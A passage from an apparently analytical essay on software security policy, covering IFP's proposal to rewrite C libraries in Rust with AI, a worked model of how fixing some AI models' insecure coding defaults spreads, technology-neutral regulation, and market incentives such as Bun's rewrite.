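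Adding forty new examples for every hundred old ones would still take an enormous number for something as common as a database query. The new examples would also have to differ from one another, because companies remove near-copies from their training data. A small, carefully checked collection would do more good in post-training, where each example has more influence. The collection should include tests of whether the code works, to avoid the problems that SafeCoder and ProSec had.

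### The Great Refactor

None of these measures does much about existing C code. *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, is the most developed plan for replacing it at public expense. It proposes creating a temporary non-profit that would use AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust. The target is 100 million lines before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million over five years.

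The proposal is slightly inconsistent about who should pay. In its summary, it calls for the US government to provide the whole $100 million, but in its detailed recommendations it calls for $50–75 million, with companies such as Google and Microsoft contributing 30 to 40 per cent of the total. It seems to have remained a proposal. Public money has gone into research on code translation, however. For example, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a $5 million DARPA award to a team from four universities as part of the TRACTOR programme.

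IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Each flaw avoided is then worth

```
0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000
```

Savings of $2 billion therefore imply about 74,000 memory errors, or 740 per million lines. That is lower than Google's figure of roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++, so it isn't absurd. But many of the libraries are decades old, and people have already fixed a lot of their flaws. Avoiding about 3,700 flaws, a twentieth of the 74,000, would be enough to cover the $100 million. This estimate leaves out what it costs other projects to adopt the new libraries, and a flaw counts as avoided only if they do adopt them.

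The budget is harder to believe than the savings. It comes to $1 a line, while Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1,000. AI has since made writing the code very cheap, but IFP expects human review to be the bottleneck, and it plans for a team of "tens" of people. If 40 people did nothing but review for five years, at 220 days a year, each would have to review almost 2,300 lines a day. That is much too fast for careful reading, so most of the code would depend on automatic checks that the old and new versions behave alike. Wallach considers this checking the hardest part of translation.

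IFP wants to translate libraries that many programs depend on, that have few resources, and that have enough tests to validate the translation. But good tests take work, and a library with two volunteers may well not have them. A project that required all three could miss some of the code that most needs help.

Rewriting can also break systems that work. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen criticises a target from a Microsoft job advertisement: "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." He admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line program in months. He worries that executives desperate to get rid of old systems will believe it. At Microsoft's target rate, one engineer would cover about 24 times as much code in a year as each of the 40 reviewers above.

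The danger is real, but it is more a reason to rewrite cautiously than to leave everything in C. A publicly funded project could run the old and new versions side by side, as Ladybird's developers did, and keep the C version available for several years so users could go back to it. It could also start with small libraries that read files or network messages, as IFP suggests, and leave factory control systems until much later.

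IFP also notes that attackers would turn to other kinds of flaw, organisations are slow to install updates, and maintainers may not know Rust. The last two limits suggest that much of the money should go to adoption. IFP plans to work with maintainers and the people who package Linux rather than impose finished libraries on them. AI agents can now produce a first translation of a library for thousands of dollars, so tests and long-term maintenance look like an even better use of public money than they did in 2025.

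### Changing a few models or many developers

The worked model of the training loop helps compare action on the second link with action on the third. In the model's worst case, developers accept AI models' defaults for 90 per cent of new code (*a* = 0.9), amplification is strong (*k* = 3), and people choosing for themselves write 30 per cent of their code insecurely (*h* = 0.3). The insecure share then settles at 93 per cent.

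Now some companies fix their models' default. Let *m* be the fixed models' share of the code written at defaults, and let *g* be the insecure share of what they write. The other models go on learning from whatever is common. The next round is then

```
s' = (1 − a)·h + a·(m·g + (1 − m)·f(s))
```

With *g* at 5 per cent, the insecure share of new code develops like this:

| Round | No models fixed | *m* = 10% | *m* = 25% | *m* = 50% |
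|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 93% | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 84% | 68% | 28% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% | 65% | 8% |
| 5 | 93% | 84% | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% | 4% | 5% |

Fixing a tenth of the output brings a small improvement that then levels off. The lock-in disappears once *m*, the fixed share of output, exceeds about 22 per cent, because the unfixed models start learning from the fixed models' code and eventually switch too. Fixing one or two widely used models could be enough. To get the same result through persuasion, developers would have to make their own choice in 38 per cent of new code instead of 10.

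These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k*. But the advantage of fixing models doesn't depend entirely on strong amplification. If the other models copied faithfully (*k* = 1), fixing a quarter of model output would still lower the long-run insecure share from 30 to 13 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, a bad default can also spread. Suppose only 3 per cent of code is insecure, and some companies adopt a new default that everyone believes is safe but that later turns out to be insecure 95 per cent of the time. If those companies' models write more than about 27 per cent of the code at default settings, insecure code doesn't stay rare, and the other models learn the mistake too. In practice people would eventually notice and correct it, but by then a lot of software could contain the flaw.

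A shared default is risky even if it is good. If 10,000 applications use login packages that each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious flaw, an average of 200 applications are affected per year, whether they are spread evenly over five packages or all use the same one. But with a single package, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an attacker can break into all 10,000 at once. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some defaults, as the studies of providers' own services found, so whoever chooses a default for security should be able to show why they chose it.

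Rules that name a particular technology carry a similar risk, because they can lock in whatever is favoured today. In their list of bad practices, CISA and the FBI tell companies to avoid DES, an encryption standard that the US government officially adopted in 1977. A law from that time that required DES by name would have done harm until it was repealed.

Lawmakers can largely avoid this by requiring a property instead of a specific product. The US guidance recommends memory-safe languages but leaves the choice among them open, so a better successor to Rust would qualify. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further. In Springlex's *Requirements for products with digital elements*, the heading of the Act's eighth recital describes its requirements as objective-oriented and technology neutral. The drawback is that such requirements are vague. A court can easily tell whether a program uses DES, but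 people will argue for years about what level of security is "appropriate".

This suggests that the law could state the required result and leave the specific default to something that people can change quickly, such as an agent's standing instructions or a framework's setup command. A company can correct a bad line in its agent's instructions within a day, whereas a new law takes years and a new model takes months.

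### Whether the market would do it anyway

Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why this needs a policy if somebody can profit by fixing the problem. A recent case gives them some support. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI* describes how Bun, a program for running JavaScript, moved from Zig to Rust. Its creator estimated that rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig would once have taken a small team a full year, with no benefit to users in the meantime, so the team had planned to address its stability problems through coding-style rules. AI made the rewrite practical, and it happened without a mandate.

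Models' defaults have also improved without a mandate, at least for database queries and, more recently, cross-site scripting. If a government had written detailed rules in 2024, many of them would have targeted problems that companies have since reduced.

But Bun was a favourable case because one team controlled the program, suffered from its crashes and had the means to replace it. Volunteers who maintain a shared library are in a very different position. IFP argues that individual companies have good reason to secure their own code, while responsibility for shared code is so scattered that nobody pays to secure it. Crashes are also easier to notice than most security flaws.

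The market is most likely to correct problems that annoy paying customers, so policy is most useful for the other problems. Disclosure is a reasonable first step because it gives customers information they need to choose a safer model, and little is lost if the market would have corrected the problem anyway. Disclosure does not help volunteer-run C libraries, which need someone to pay for tests and maintenance however good the next model's defaults are.
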